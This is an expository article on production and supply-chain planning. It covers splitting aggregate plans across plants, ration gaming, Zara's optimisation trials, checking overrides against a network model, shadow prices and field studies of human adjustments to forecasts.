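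Bitran and Hax's optimisation had the lowest costs but more late orders than Hax and Meal's rule. It was the better choice only if a late unit cost the company less than $1.01 per four-week period, so even choosing a splitting rule requires somebody to judge what a late delivery costs. Hax helped to devise both methods and co-wrote the comparison, which used simulated data and so can't establish what a real factory would save.

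### When a feasible total has no feasible split

Suppose a promotion is expected to lift Y's demand from 600 to 800 units a week. Total demand rises to 1,800, so 2,400 units of stock and production will last 1.33 weeks. Equal run-out sets production at 733 units of X and 867 of Y. The total is still 1,600, which is within the plants' combined capacity of 1,680, but South can make only 800 of Y, and North can't use its spare capacity for Y.

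The planner settles on 800 of each, with North making X and South making Y. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Split | X made | Y made | X lasts (weeks) | Y lasts (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past shares | 1,000 | 600 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Equal run-out (South cannot make it) | 733 | 867 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Planner's split | 800 | 800 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Total raised to 1,680 | 880 | 800 | 1.48 | 1.25 |

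The planner's split costs $17,600, $160 more than before, because 80 units move from North to South. It also leaves South no slack. If South slows down as it fills, as in the earlier congestion example, it will finish only 700 units of Y in the first week. Together with the 200 in stock, that is still enough to meet the week's demand.

In this case equal run-out fails but other splits work. With a bigger promotion, no split would meet demand. If customers wanted 1,100 units of Y, the company could supply at most 1,000 (200 from stock and 800 from South). Total demand would be 2,100 and total supply 2,400, so a plan made only in totals would show 300 units to spare even though Y was 100 units short.

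Totals can also be misleading when they pool the stock of different products. Suppose demand is back to normal, with customers wanting 1,000 units of X and 600 of Y, and the company holds 1,200 units of X and none of Y. It needs to make 600 units of Y. Subtracting total stock from total demand gives only 400, because this counts the 200 surplus units of X as if they could meet demand for Y. Bitran and Tirupati describe a three-period example of the same problem from Bitran and Hax's 1977 paper.

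They avoid it by using effective demand, which is each item's demand minus its own stock, or zero if the stock is larger. Here it is zero for X and 600 for Y, so the company has to make 600 units. The surplus X reduces next week's effective demand for X to 800.

Effective demand corrects for stock but not for South's capacity. In the bigger promotion, with the original stocks, effective demand is 400 for X and 900 for Y. The total of 1,300 is well within the two plants' combined capacity, but South can't make the 900 units of Y.

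A split that works this week may leave the wrong stocks for a later week. In 1975 Gabbay found conditions that, combined with effective demand, guarantee a workable split for every feasible total in this kind of model. Checking them requires item-level data for the whole planning horizon, and avoiding that data was one of the main reasons to plan in totals. *Consistency of the Disaggregation Process in Hierarchical Planning* (Erschler, Fontan and Mercé, 1986) made the conditions easier to compute, but they still require that data.

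The split also determines which customers will eventually go short. If the promotion continues, the planner's 800 and 800 will keep Y's stock at 200 while X's stock falls by 200 units a week, leaving X's customers short in the fourth week. The planner could protect them by making less Y, but the company may already have promised a supermarket enough Y for the whole promotion.

The planner can also send the total back for revision. Head office chose 1,600 when weekly demand was 1,600 units, but demand is now 1,800. Raising the total to 1,680 would use North's 80 spare units and make X's stock last five weeks instead of three. It would cost another $800 a week, which someone at head office would have to approve.

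### Fair shares and inflated requests

After deciding how much Y to make, a planner may still have to divide it among the places that sell it. Suppose two depots, East and West, each need 500 units a week, and South has 800 to send. Cutting both requests by the same percentage gives them 400 each. But if East already holds 200 units and West has none, equal run-out gives East 300 and West 500, so that each has a week's supply. West's manager would call that fair, but East's might complain that head office was penalising the depot for keeping a reserve.

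Proportional cuts also reward exaggeration. If East expects a cut and asks for 700 units, it gets 467 and West gets 333. West then has a reason to ask for 700 too, and if it does, each gets 400 again. Head office now sees requests for 1,400 units instead of 1,000, and may expand South to meet demand that doesn't exist.

Economists call this ration gaming. In 1997 Lee and colleagues proposed it as a cause of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up a supply chain. Cachon and Lariviere showed in 1999 that a supplier can remove the reason to exaggerate by ranking its customers and filling their orders in sequence. If East comes first, asking for 700 only brings it 200 units it doesn't want. But West then gets only 300, even if both depots are honest.

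However, *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) reports that ranking doesn't stop hoarding. The study covered 73 large stores of a Chinese supermarket chain over 1,370 days. One distribution centre served all the stores, first come, first served. It filled 95% of orders for a product when it had plenty in stock, but only 36% when its stock was in the lowest tenth of its usual range.

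Store staff could see the distribution centre's stock when they ordered. On a given day, a store had a 9.6% chance of ordering a product when the centre had plenty and a 12.8% chance when it was running low, an increase of about a third. The increase appeared in 60 of the 61 stores with at least 10,000 observations. These stores were ordering early in case the centre had nothing left the following week. They wanted the extra stock, so they were not exaggerating their orders.

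Strong sales could both empty the distribution centre and prompt more orders, so the raw difference doesn't prove that stores were hoarding. Bray and colleagues supported the hoarding explanation with regressions and an estimated model of the stores' ordering decisions. They calculate that these runs on the centre's stock increased their measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. The chain's software recommended orders without considering the centre's stock, but staff could change the recommendations and did so for about 10% of orders.

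### Zara's field test

Similar incentives existed at the fashion retailer Zara, which had more than a thousand stores. Each week, store managers requested quantities of each garment in each size without knowing how much the warehouse held, and warehouse staff cut the requests to fit the stock. Caro and Gallien worked with Zara to replace this process. In *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (2007), they say they believe managers often asked for more than they needed because Zara rewarded them mainly for their own store's sales.

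Under the new process, the software forecast demand from past sales and managers' requests, and an optimiser chose the shipments that would maximise predicted sales across the network. The model also included the fact that when a garment ran out in a main size, such as medium, staff usually took the other sizes off display. Sending one medium shirt to a store that had run out could therefore put its remaining shirts back on sale, so the shirt was worth more there than in a store that already had several mediums.

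Zara tested the process in 2006 at its Arteixo warehouse, while its Zaragoza warehouse kept shipping the same garments the old way. Ten of the fifteen garments in the trial had enough data to analyse. Caro and Gallien matched each one with a similar garment outside the trial and compared how results for the two changed over the same weeks. They repeated the comparison at Zaragoza, where any apparent effect had to be an error in their method.

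At Arteixo, the share of shipped units that sold rose by 3.0 percentage points relative to the matched garments, and the estimated share of demand the stores met rose by 5.2 points. At Zaragoza, the first measure fell by 2.4 points and the second rose by 3.8, so much of Arteixo's gain in demand met could be error. Caro and Gallien consider the average of the two measures a more reliable estimate of the change in sales. This average was 4.1% at Arteixo and 0.7% at Zaragoza, which suggests that the new process increased sales by 3% to 4%.

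The average was positive for all ten garments at Arteixo, but the sample was small, and Caro and Gallien say they could not construct a rigorous confidence interval. The published version of *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (2010) puts the gain at $275 million in revenue for 2007, extrapolating from those ten garments to the whole company. Zara adopted the process for all its products, and *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* (2010) describes its use in 1,500 stores.

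Warehouse staff were free to change the optimiser's shipments but made very few changes after the first couple of runs, so almost all of the gain came from the new process rather than from their corrections. Under the old process, managers had reason to inflate their requests, and a small team had to balance hundreds of garments across more than a thousand stores. The trial addressed both weaknesses at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixing each one.

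### Whether a finer model removes the need for judgement

Zara's results support the view that people split totals by hand only because their models are too coarse. Some of the original objections to one large, detailed model were about computing power, and those have weakened. Microsoft now solves a very large planning model every hour. A planner who wants less overtime can also lower the overtime limit in a detailed model and run it again.

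A company can also keep separate models and make them agree. Graves (1982), in *Using Lagrangean Techniques to Solve Hierarchical Production Planning Problems*, penalised differences between the stock levels in the total plan and those in the detailed plan. His method adjusts the penalties over repeated rounds to make the two plans consistent.

In the two-plant company, a finer model needs only one more constraint, a limit of 800 on Y. Bitran and Tirupati give a version of equal run-out that accepts such limits. It minimises the sum of the squared differences between each item's run-out time and the overall run-out time. With a total of 1,600 and Y capped at 800, it gives 800 of each item, as the planner did. The software can therefore calculate this split once somebody enters South's limit.

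The bigger promotion is harder to automate because more detail about machines and stock won't determine what the company owes each customer. Customers want 1,100 units of Y and the company has 1,000. Suppose a supermarket chain has ordered 600 and small shops have ordered 500. If every missing unit costs $30, the shortage costs $3,000 whether the optimiser takes all 100 units from the supermarket, all 100 from the shops or 50 from each. If somebody raises the supermarket's penalty to $31, the shops bear the whole shortage. A company that wants to share the shortage has to add that aim to the model too.

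Zara's optimiser also depends on a judgement of this kind. A shirt shipped today can't go to a different store next week without another journey, so the user has to enter a value for each unit kept in the warehouse, a setting labelled "aggressiveness" on the software's screen. Caro and Gallien acknowledge that the amount shipped depends critically on this value and that they have no rigorous method for choosing it.

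More detailed models also need more detailed forecasts. In the two-plant example, equal run-out exceeds South's capacity only if Y's demand rises above about 714 units a week. If the promotion lifts Y's demand to 700 instead of 800, the rule gives 812 units of X and 788 of Y, which the plants can make. Somebody still has to estimate how well the promotion will work, and a detailed model will calculate the plan as if that estimate were certain.

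At Zara, people still made some of these judgements after the optimiser took over the routine work. Caro and Gallien report that the warehouse team spent less time entering data and more time handling exceptions and testing scenarios. Before finalising a shipment, the team could change the value assigned to stock kept in the warehouse and see how the allocation changed.

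## Checking what a change at one site does to the others

The plan has North make 800 units of X and South make 800 of Y, which leaves North with machine time for another 80 units. Suppose every unit of either product needs one component from an outside supplier, who delivers 1,600 a week for the two plants together. North's planner notices the idle machines, overrides the plan and builds 80 more units of X. The components for them come out of South's share, so South makes 720 units of Y.

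With 200 already in stock, the company has 920 units of Y to sell instead of 1,000. Customers ask for 950 during the promotion, more than the forecast of 800, so the company is 30 units short, at a cost of $900. The change adds no sales of X, because the 1,400 units in the original plan already covered demand of 1,000.

| | 800 X and 800 Y | 880 X and 720 Y | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's production bill | $8,000 | $8,800 | +$800 |
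| South's production bill | $9,600 | $8,640 | −$960 |
| Shortage of Y | $0 | $900 | +$900 |
| Company total | $17,600 | $18,340 | +$740 |

The shortage is a cross-site effect, a cost or benefit that a decision at one site causes at another. It doesn't appear in North's figures, where output rises, idle time disappears and the extra units cost the usual $10 each. South's manager sees only that too few components arrived and may well blame the supplier.

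If customers had wanted only 800 units of Y, the override would have saved the company $160, because North is the cheaper plant. North's planner might then reasonably repeat it. But Y's stock would fall from 200 to 120 and then to 40, and in the third week customers would go 40 units short even though demand matched the forecast exactly.

### Other links between sites

Sites that share no components may still share transport. A parcel-trucking study by Ojha, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Optimization-based Learning for Outbound Load Planning in Parcel Delivery Service Networks*, gives the example of trailers that hold 50 units each. Two trailers carry 100 units, so if a site adds half a unit to that load, the company needs a third trailer.

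Stock transfers link the places that sell a product. If head office moves 100 units of Y from the East depot to the West depot, West is less likely to run out and East is more likely to, and neither can sell the goods while they are on the road. Customers' orders can also link sites, because a supermarket that ordered X and Y for the same promotion may refuse one without the other. A shortage at South can then hold up goods that North made on time.

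By-products create a tighter link, because a plant that starts making one product may have no choice about making another.

### Rerunning the network with the change fixed

To check an override, the planner enters it as a fixed decision and lets the optimiser recompute everything else. With North fixed at 880 units of X, the rerun cuts South to 720 units of Y. The planner should list every site whose plan changed before looking at the total cost, since a small change in the total can hide a large loss at one site and a large gain at another.

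Here the total is misleading. The rerun shows a saving of $160 at the forecast demand of 800 units of Y, but the planner has to repeat it with higher demand to find the risk. The override saves money until demand reaches about 925 units. Each further unit, up to 1,000, adds $30 to the loss. At 1,000 units or more, the override leaves the company $2,240 worse off.

Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026) describe a similar method for sending relief supplies ahead of a storm in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*. They first use the most likely forecast to choose where to place supplies. They then hold those stocks fixed and recompute the deliveries for five possible landfalls. The model can change where the stock is delivered but can't move it between storage sites, and any stock in the storm's path is lost. For each landfall they record the delivery time and unmet demand, then weight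 the results by probability. A production planner could do the same with four or five levels of demand for Y.

The check also has to cover several weeks. North's planner has a reasonable argument for making more X, because the 800 and 800 plan runs 200 units short of it in the fourth week of the promotion. But North could build those 200 units by making 80, 80 and 40 more than planned in the second, third and fourth weeks. Starting in the first week gains nothing and uses up 80 units of Y that would have protected the company against a surge.

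Finally, someone has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. North's planner shouldn't decide alone, because North gets the extra output while South's customers bear the shortage. The company can decide in advance who may accept a loss that one site causes at another, and up to what amount. For example, South's planner might be allowed to accept a small loss, while the decision on a $2,240 loss would go to whoever is responsible for missed orders at both plants.

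### Shadow prices as internal prices

Rerunning the network model for every small change takes time. Head office could instead charge each plant the shadow price of any shared resource it takes from the others.

Suppose the promotion will last six weeks. Customers will want 10,800 units of X and Y in total. The company has 800 in stock and components for 9,600 more, so it will fall 400 units short. With one more component, South could make another unit for $12 and avoid a $30 shortage, so the component's shadow price is $18. If head office charges North that price, each unit of X costs North $28. A unit is worth making if it will prevent a $30 shortage during the promotion, but not if it will still be in the warehouse when the promotion ends. North's planner can work this out without seeing South's schedule.

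The idea goes back to Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet economist who helped invent linear programming. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) restates his test for a good plan, which is that there must be prices at which every activity in use breaks even and no idle activity would make a profit. The two-plant company passes this test over the six weeks if North also pays $2 for each unit of its scarce machine time. A unit of X then costs $10 + $18 + $2 and a unit of Y costs $12 + $18. Both come to $30, the value of avoiding a shortage.

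In *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024), Amazon researchers Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues tested this kind of price on products that share a warehouse. They replaced limits on storage and incoming goods with a price for using each. The buying system can then decide each product's order separately, and raising the price shrinks the orders until they fit within the limits. The researchers trained a neural network to forecast future prices directly, instead of simulating the whole system forward, which is the usual method.

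In tests on historical data, the researchers' method earned more and stayed closer to capacity limits than standard methods, with improvements of up to 50%. Amazon had only one historical record of its capacity limits, so the researchers generated many plausible alternatives. The tests covered one facility and did not include a live trial, so they are stronger evidence that prices can coordinate products than that prices can coordinate sites.

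An internal price, like any shadow price, is reliable only for small changes. *Integrating Learning and Optimization for Open Transport Capacity Pooling under Disruption* (2026) shows that multiplying the price by the size of a change gives only a bound on the effect. Suppose the supplier offers one extra delivery of 500 components for a flat $8,000. At the internal price of $18 each, 500 components would be worth $9,000, but the company is only 400 short, so the delivery is worth $7,200 and accepting it would lose $800.

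The offer is also all-or-nothing, so the planner has to run the model with and without the delivery and compare the totals. The same applies to a third trailer or an extra shift.

Planners can at least catch a price that is too high. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026), which covers networks that can reassign work between sites, caps the value of a unit of capacity at the shortage penalty minus the cost of serving the customer. In the two-plant company, that cap is $20 per component, the $30 penalty minus North's $10 cost. A planner who sees a component priced at $25 should look for an error in the data.

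### When making one product forces another

When a plant makes by-products, using a price for each product can be worse than using no prices. *Coupling-Aware Sales and Operations Planning with Forced Co-Production in Polymer Production Plants* (Arief, Pratama and colleagues, 2026) studies an Indonesian plant where three production lines share one stream of raw material. The plant pays for a fixed amount of material each month whether or not it has orders, and can store very little. The first two lines can't use the whole stream, so whenever the first line runs, the third has to make granules from at least a fifth of the stream. The grade of polymer on the first line also restricts what the other two can make.

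The plant's planning workbook ranks grades by price minus direct cost per ton and fills the month from the top of the list, leaving out the granules that come with each grade. In an example from the study, grade A earns $105 a ton and grade B earns $100, so the workbook ranks A above B. In an hour the plant makes 20 tons of either grade and 10 tons of granules. B's granules earn $20 a ton, so an hour of B is worth $2,200. If nobody wants any more of A's granules, each ton of them loses its full production cost, around $900 at this plant, and an hour of A loses $6,900.

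Arief and colleagues instead rank each grade by the combined hourly profit of all three lines, and count a by-product only as a cost once demand for it is met. For January 2025, the grade ranked ninth by margin came first, at $6,473 an hour. The two grades with the highest margins were worth 43% to 46% less.

The researchers then used the plant's data to plan the first three months of 2025 by each method. Ranking by margin gave an operating profit of $6.50 million, ranking by the hour gave $6.99 million (7.6% more), and full optimisation gave $8.31 million (28% more). Ranking by the hour therefore captured only about a quarter of the possible gain. It covers one month at a time and leaves out the value of stock built for the next.

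The hourly ranking also works poorly when demand runs out. A plant that follows it sells a by-product as fast as possible and then has to keep making it at a loss. A slower rate would have made the demand last. In random test problems where demand ran out and grades shared by-products, this cost 2% of the best possible profit on average and 34% at worst. Minimum production runs, another all-or-nothing limit, cost much less at this plant, under 0.5%.

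When the researchers cut the feed rate by 10%, the old margin ranking did slightly better, because hours were no longer scarce. The plant now has a planning tool based on the full model, but all of these profits, including the one for current practice, come from model runs rather than the plant's accounts.

### Order swings along a chain

North's planner could learn about South's shortage within the week. In a longer supply chain, the effects of a decision can take weeks to reach the person who made it, and by then they look like somebody else's doing. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied this with the Beer Distribution Game, a board game from MIT that researchers have since given to language models. Four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each fills orders from the player below and places orders with the player above, except the factory,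 which brews the beer. Goods take several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order for a case costs $1.

The players try to minimise their team's total cost but may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers want four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there.

That single step produced large swings. Retailers ran low and ordered more. Then wholesalers ran low, and the shortage passed up the chain. Factory orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. When all the beer arrived, stocks overshot and orders collapsed. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no extra information.

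Sterman found that a rule of the following kind explained most of the variation in the players' orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × units already on order)

Here α is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the units already on order the player takes into account. The best value for both was 1, but β averaged only 0.34. One factory player, with an α of 0.65 and a β of zero, ordered about two-thirds of the missing beer, saw that none had arrived, and ordered it again the next week and the week after. The distributor's orders had risen from 4 to 20 cases a week, and the factory's rose from 4 to 50. On another team, a factory player who counted all the beer on order made the swings smaller.

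Replacing the players with rules fitted to their own decisions cut costs by only about 5%, so most of the loss came from their usual way of ordering rather than from inconsistency in applying it. The players rarely blamed their own ordering. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, most drew a rise followed by a fall, and many were shocked to learn that it had stayed flat.

Better forecasts alone would probably not have helped much. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) found that the swings still appeared in a version of the game where every player knew the distribution of demand and the usual operational causes were absent.

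The game is harsher than most companies, where planners can talk to each other. Sterman doubts that individual managers forget their own orders. He suspects that the problem arises in markets where competitors can't see each other's outstanding orders. He dropped games with faulty records, so his results come from only 11 of the 48 games played, with 44 people. The dropped games tended to be slightly worse, so the true average may be higher.

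Planners inside one company can still make the same mistake if they don't share their orders. If South's planner and North's planner each order 80 components to replace the ones North took from South, the company will have 80 too many when both deliveries arrive. The network check should therefore include everything already on order, whoever ordered it.

### When the optimiser's own plan moves too much

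An optimiser can disturb other sites as well. Ojha and colleagues worked with a large parcel carrier whose planners adjust each terminal's trailers during the two weeks before the day of operation. Many parcels can travel through alternative intermediate terminals and still arrive on time, which means many plans need the same number of trailers. A model that only minimises trailer capacity can return any of them. As total parcel volume rose gradually, its plans for one destination jumped between one and six trailers.

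The researchers gave the model three goals in strict order. It first minimises trailer capacity, then stays as close as possible to an existing reference plan, and finally minimises diversions from parcels' preferred routes. Because trailer capacity comes first, staying close to the reference plan doesn't add any trailers in principle. With these goals, the plans for the same destination varied between one and two trailers.

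The model could take an hour to solve, which is too slow for a planner trying out changes. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the number of trailers and added a step that repairs any plan without enough room. At the largest terminal, this method took about 2.5 seconds. A measure of how much the plans varied fell from about 7,000 under the original model to 565. The new method's plans needed about 5% more capacity than the proven minimum, compared with about 1% for the original model after half an hour.

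Ojha and colleagues say planners are unlikely to trust a model whose plan changes completely when volume barely moves. They also expect planners to prefer plans close to the reference, because these take less effort to review and approve. This is plausible, but the study measured plans and did not test planners' reactions.

A stronger reason to keep a plan stable is that changes to it affect other terminals. The reference plan comes from a plan for the whole network, so staying close to it gives some protection to terminals that the model doesn't include. The optimised plans used 12% to 15% less trailer capacity than plans that imitated how planners work, but they sent about 17% of parcel volume through alternative terminals, compared with 9% in the imitated plans. The researchers acknowledge that those terminals may not be equipped for the extra parcels. Added sorting work there could therefore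 offset some of the saving.

### Links that the model leaves out

No planner could trace all of these effects by hand. The largest terminal in the trucking study handles about 20,000 groups of parcels and sends them to 1,602 destinations. Even the polymer plant, with only three lines, has 82 workable combinations of grades. In networks like these, a planner who overrides the plan without rerunning the optimisation is guessing how the change will affect the other sites.

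But a rerun can show only the links that are in the model. Ojha and colleagues planned one terminal at a time because planning the carrier's whole network at once would be too hard to compute. If the two-plant model left out the limit of 1,600 components, the rerun would show North making 880 units and South still making 800. The override would appear to cost $800 for 80 useful units of X and do no harm elsewhere.

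Somebody at South or in the purchasing department would know about the limit on components. So North's planner should ring South even when the rerun shows no effect there, and ask what else the plants share, such as a repair technician, a set of moulds or a lorry. Once South's planner mentions the components, an analyst can add the limit to the next rerun.

Other claims are harder to check. South's planner may say that a customer will leave if an order arrives in two parts. That may be true, or the planner may want to keep the components. Whoever checks the claim can ask how often the company has split that customer's orders before and what happened afterwards.

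## Deciding when to change the optimiser's plan

After checking a change against the rest of the network, a planner still has to decide whether to make it. North's planner may have a hunch that demand for X is about to jump, and South's may feel sure that a customer will leave. The network check can show what acting on these beliefs would cost, but not how often such beliefs are right. To learn that, someone has to compare people's decisions with the software's proposals over many cases and see which did better.

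### When people change forecasts

In the largest comparison of this kind, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, along with data on what customers then bought. For each product they had both the software's forecast and the final one, which managers usually agreed at a review meeting. Changing a forecast is an input adjustment, because the company plans production and stock from the final figure.

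*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives 75% as the average share of forecasts that people adjusted, but the share across all 60,000 forecasts was 19%, because most of the data came from a retailer that adjusted few of its forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives shares of 61% to 92% at the other three companies, all manufacturers, and 8% and 14% for two groups of products at the retailer. The retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they left most of them alone.

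The table shows how the changes at the manufacturers turned out, using figures from the 2006 version. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| | Forecasts raised | Forecasts lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Average error of the software's forecast | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error of the software's forecast | 20.2% | 20.7% |
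| Median error after the change | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% |
| Right direction, but too far | 32.0% | 25.2% |

Lowering a forecast usually made it more accurate. Raising one increased the average error but slightly reduced the median error. Fildes and colleagues attribute this difference to a few increases that made forecasts much less accurate.

The gains from lowering forecasts and the losses from raising them nearly cancel out. Fildes and Goodwin report that people's changes cut the manufacturers' average error by only 3.6 percentage points, and that the cut would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned increases. That second figure looks too high, because the table gives a gain of 20.3 points for the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all 7,405 changed forecasts, as the 3.6 is, the gain from a ban would have been about 9 points.

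The error measure also makes increases look worse than decreases. If a company forecasts 1,000 units and sells 500, the error is 100%, but if it forecasts 500 and sells 1,000, the error is only 50%. Lowered forecasts may also look more accurate than they were, because a company that expects to sell less may stock less and run out, which holds sales down to the forecast. Neither effect explains why people wrongly raised forecasts more often than they wrongly lowered them, so the bias towards optimism is probably real even if the table exaggerates how much it harms accuracy.

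Larger changes were in the right direction more often than smaller ones. For increases, the figures were 74% for the larger half and 55% for the smaller half; for reductions, they were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a big change takes courage, so people make one only when they have good information, whereas many small changes are tweaks to show that the forecaster is still doing the job.

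Fildes and colleagues tested the effect of blocking small changes by cancelling the smaller half of the changes in a later part of the data. At the manufacturers, this raised the average error from 42.5% to 45.1% for increases and from 29.8% to 36.0% for reductions. Many of the small reductions were in the right direction but should have been larger. Blocking small changes may still save time, which matters to a company like the drug manufacturer in the study, whose 17 review meetings a month took up about 80 hours of managers' time.

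Halving every increase people made to the software's forecasts cut the average error on those forecasts from 42.5% to 38.1%, but halving the reductions raised their error from 29.8% to 49.3%. The researchers also fitted a rule to each company's past changes, which weighted people's information by how useful it had been. For increases, this rule produced an average error of 32.9%, almost the same as the 32.3% from leaving the software's forecast alone.

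Some of the changes made up for bad software. At the food manufacturer and the retailer, a forecast that repeated the last period's sales compared well with the system's forecast. None of the companies had tuned its forecasting method properly, and the screens made it hard to see how wrong earlier forecasts had been. A company whose staff change nine forecasts in ten, as the food manufacturer's did, should examine its forecasting method before trying to restrain the staff.

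### Two experiments with car parts

Forecast errors aren't measured in money. Two field experiments in car-parts retail did measure profit, and they point in opposite directions.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer whose software flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores. The company's merchants, the buyers who decide what the stores stock, could refuse. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), merchants refused more than half the time. In a 12-month experiment involving more than 30,000 products, the company honoured the merchants' refusals in some stores and overrode them in a random selection of others.

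The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. Most car parts are for older models and sell at a steady or falling rate, so the losses on those outweighed the gains on new ones.

The researchers draw on interviews to explain the gains on new products. A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it with parts from the original manufacturers, so a shop like this one gets none of the early demand. The manufacturers know which parts are failing, and merchants talk to them. According to George Mason University, a merchant can get such information by taking a supplier contact out for a drink.

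In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecast that an algorithm then used to set the stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with the algorithm alone.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix* shows how unevenly that gain was spread. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The tenth of products that had earned the most gross margin in the previous year accounted for 66% of the net gain, and the top fifth for 97%. In three of the lower tenths, the merchants' adjustments reduced profit. Letting merchants adjust only the top three-tenths would have earned about 7% more than letting them adjust everything. That estimate is a little high, because the researchers chose the cutoff after seeing which groups had gained.

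Both experiments measured profit as the margin on sales minus the cost of holding stock, and the direction of each result stayed the same under higher and lower assumptions about that cost. Both may also have involved the same retailer, since George Mason University reported in 2021 that Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning further experiments with the retailer from the first experiment.

### Whether inputs are safer than outputs

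Together, the two experiments suggest adjusting the optimiser's inputs rather than overriding its outputs. This makes sense because the optimiser recalculates the rest of the plan after an input adjustment but not after an override.

But the experiments differed in several other ways, any of which could explain the results. In 2020 the merchants could intervene only on products the software had already identified as poor sellers. Saving a weak product is an optimistic decision, much like raising a forecast. The 2025 merchants worked on a wider range of products and could raise or lower a forecast.

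The 2020 merchants also had to choose between keeping a product and dropping it, so a merchant who thought the software was half right could not act on that. In 2025, merchants could adjust the software's forecast without rejecting it. For established products, the average change was 17% for those with high margins and 13% for those with low margins.

Other evidence counts against the rule. The raised forecasts at the manufacturers were all input adjustments, and on average they did harm. The 2025 merchants changed only inputs but still lost money on some low-margin products. In 2020, merchants who overrode the output for new products made money. All of these results fit the quality of the person's information better than they fit whether the person changed an input or an output.

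The age of the product doesn't explain everything either. In 2025, merchants' adjustments also raised profit on established products with high margins. Kesavan and colleagues interpret their results through motivation, opportunity and ability: high margins give merchants a reason to take care, new products leave them room to contribute, and large suppliers can tell them more. Neither experiment settles the matter, because neither randomly assigned the same merchants to change forecasts for some products and finished plans for others.

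So the case for preferring inputs is based on the arithmetic of the network rather than on these experiments. A mistaken input adjustment can also do more damage than a mistaken override. If North's planner types in a forecast of 1,500 for X by mistake, the optimiser will move parts, machine time and stock at both plants to meet demand that doesn't exist.

A further study of a car-parts retailer shows how hard it is to judge overrides by counting them. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who overrode a model's stocking recommendations about 48% of the time in one product category. In 53% of all decisions, they were right either to follow the model or to override it in the direction they did. This figure doesn't show whether the overrides helped, because always following the model might have led to more right decisions or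 fewer.

### Zara's clearance sales

Zara met little resistance when an optimiser took over its shipments, but it had more trouble using one for prices. At the end of each season it holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager per country decides the price cuts, usually every week. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommended these prices raised revenue by almost 6%. When Zara introduced the software more widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations.

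Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used data from seven sales campaigns to find out why. Before they had the software, managers had set prices largely by run-out time, which is a reasonable way to decide what a factory should make next but a poor way to set prices. Suppose a store has 100 shirts left. At €20 it will sell 60 and take €1,200, while at €10 it will sell them all and take €1,000. A manager who goes by run-out time will cut the price to €10, even though the store will take €200 less.

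In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week the stock would last, and their departures were 10.8% larger. They were also 6.8% more likely to depart from it for each additional price they had to set. Franchise managers, if anything, followed the software's recommendations more when they had many prices to set. These are associations, but the stock result is consistent with managers keeping their old habit.

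Zara then changed the screen twice without changing the recommendations. It first displayed the revenue figure that the software was designed to maximise, which had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. Later it added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, the rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%, and revenue also rose.

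The supermarket managers who moved orders to quieter days overrode their software because it ignored the work of unpacking. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca say the overrides at Zara had no comparable cause, as the software's goal there matched the company's. A high rate of overrides can therefore mean that the model omits a cost, or that its users are still working towards an old target. The rate alone won't show which is true, but asking managers what they were trying to achieve might.

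### How good the information has to be

A planner who has useful information and usually changes a forecast in the right direction can still make it worse by changing it too much. Suppose the software's forecast for Y is always off by 50 units, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The planner changes it by 100 units each time and picks the right direction three times in four. A correct change overshoots and leaves an error of 50 units the other way, while a wrong one increases the error to 150, so the average error rises from 50 to 75. If the planner had used the same information but changed the forecast by only 25 units each time, the average error would have fallen to 37.5.

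Kesavan and colleagues give a general version of this. If e is the software's error and c is the planner's change, the error afterwards is e + c, and its variance is:

variance of e + variance of c + 2 × covariance of e and c

The last term is negative when people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their changes reduce the variance of the error only if the covariance is more negative than half the variance of the changes. In the 2025 experiment, the merchants' changes added a variance of 2,361, but the covariance was −2,065. Doubling the covariance gives a reduction of 4,130, so the variance of the error fell by about 1,768. The merchants' average change was close to zero, which means they were correcting particular products rather than shifting every forecast up or down.

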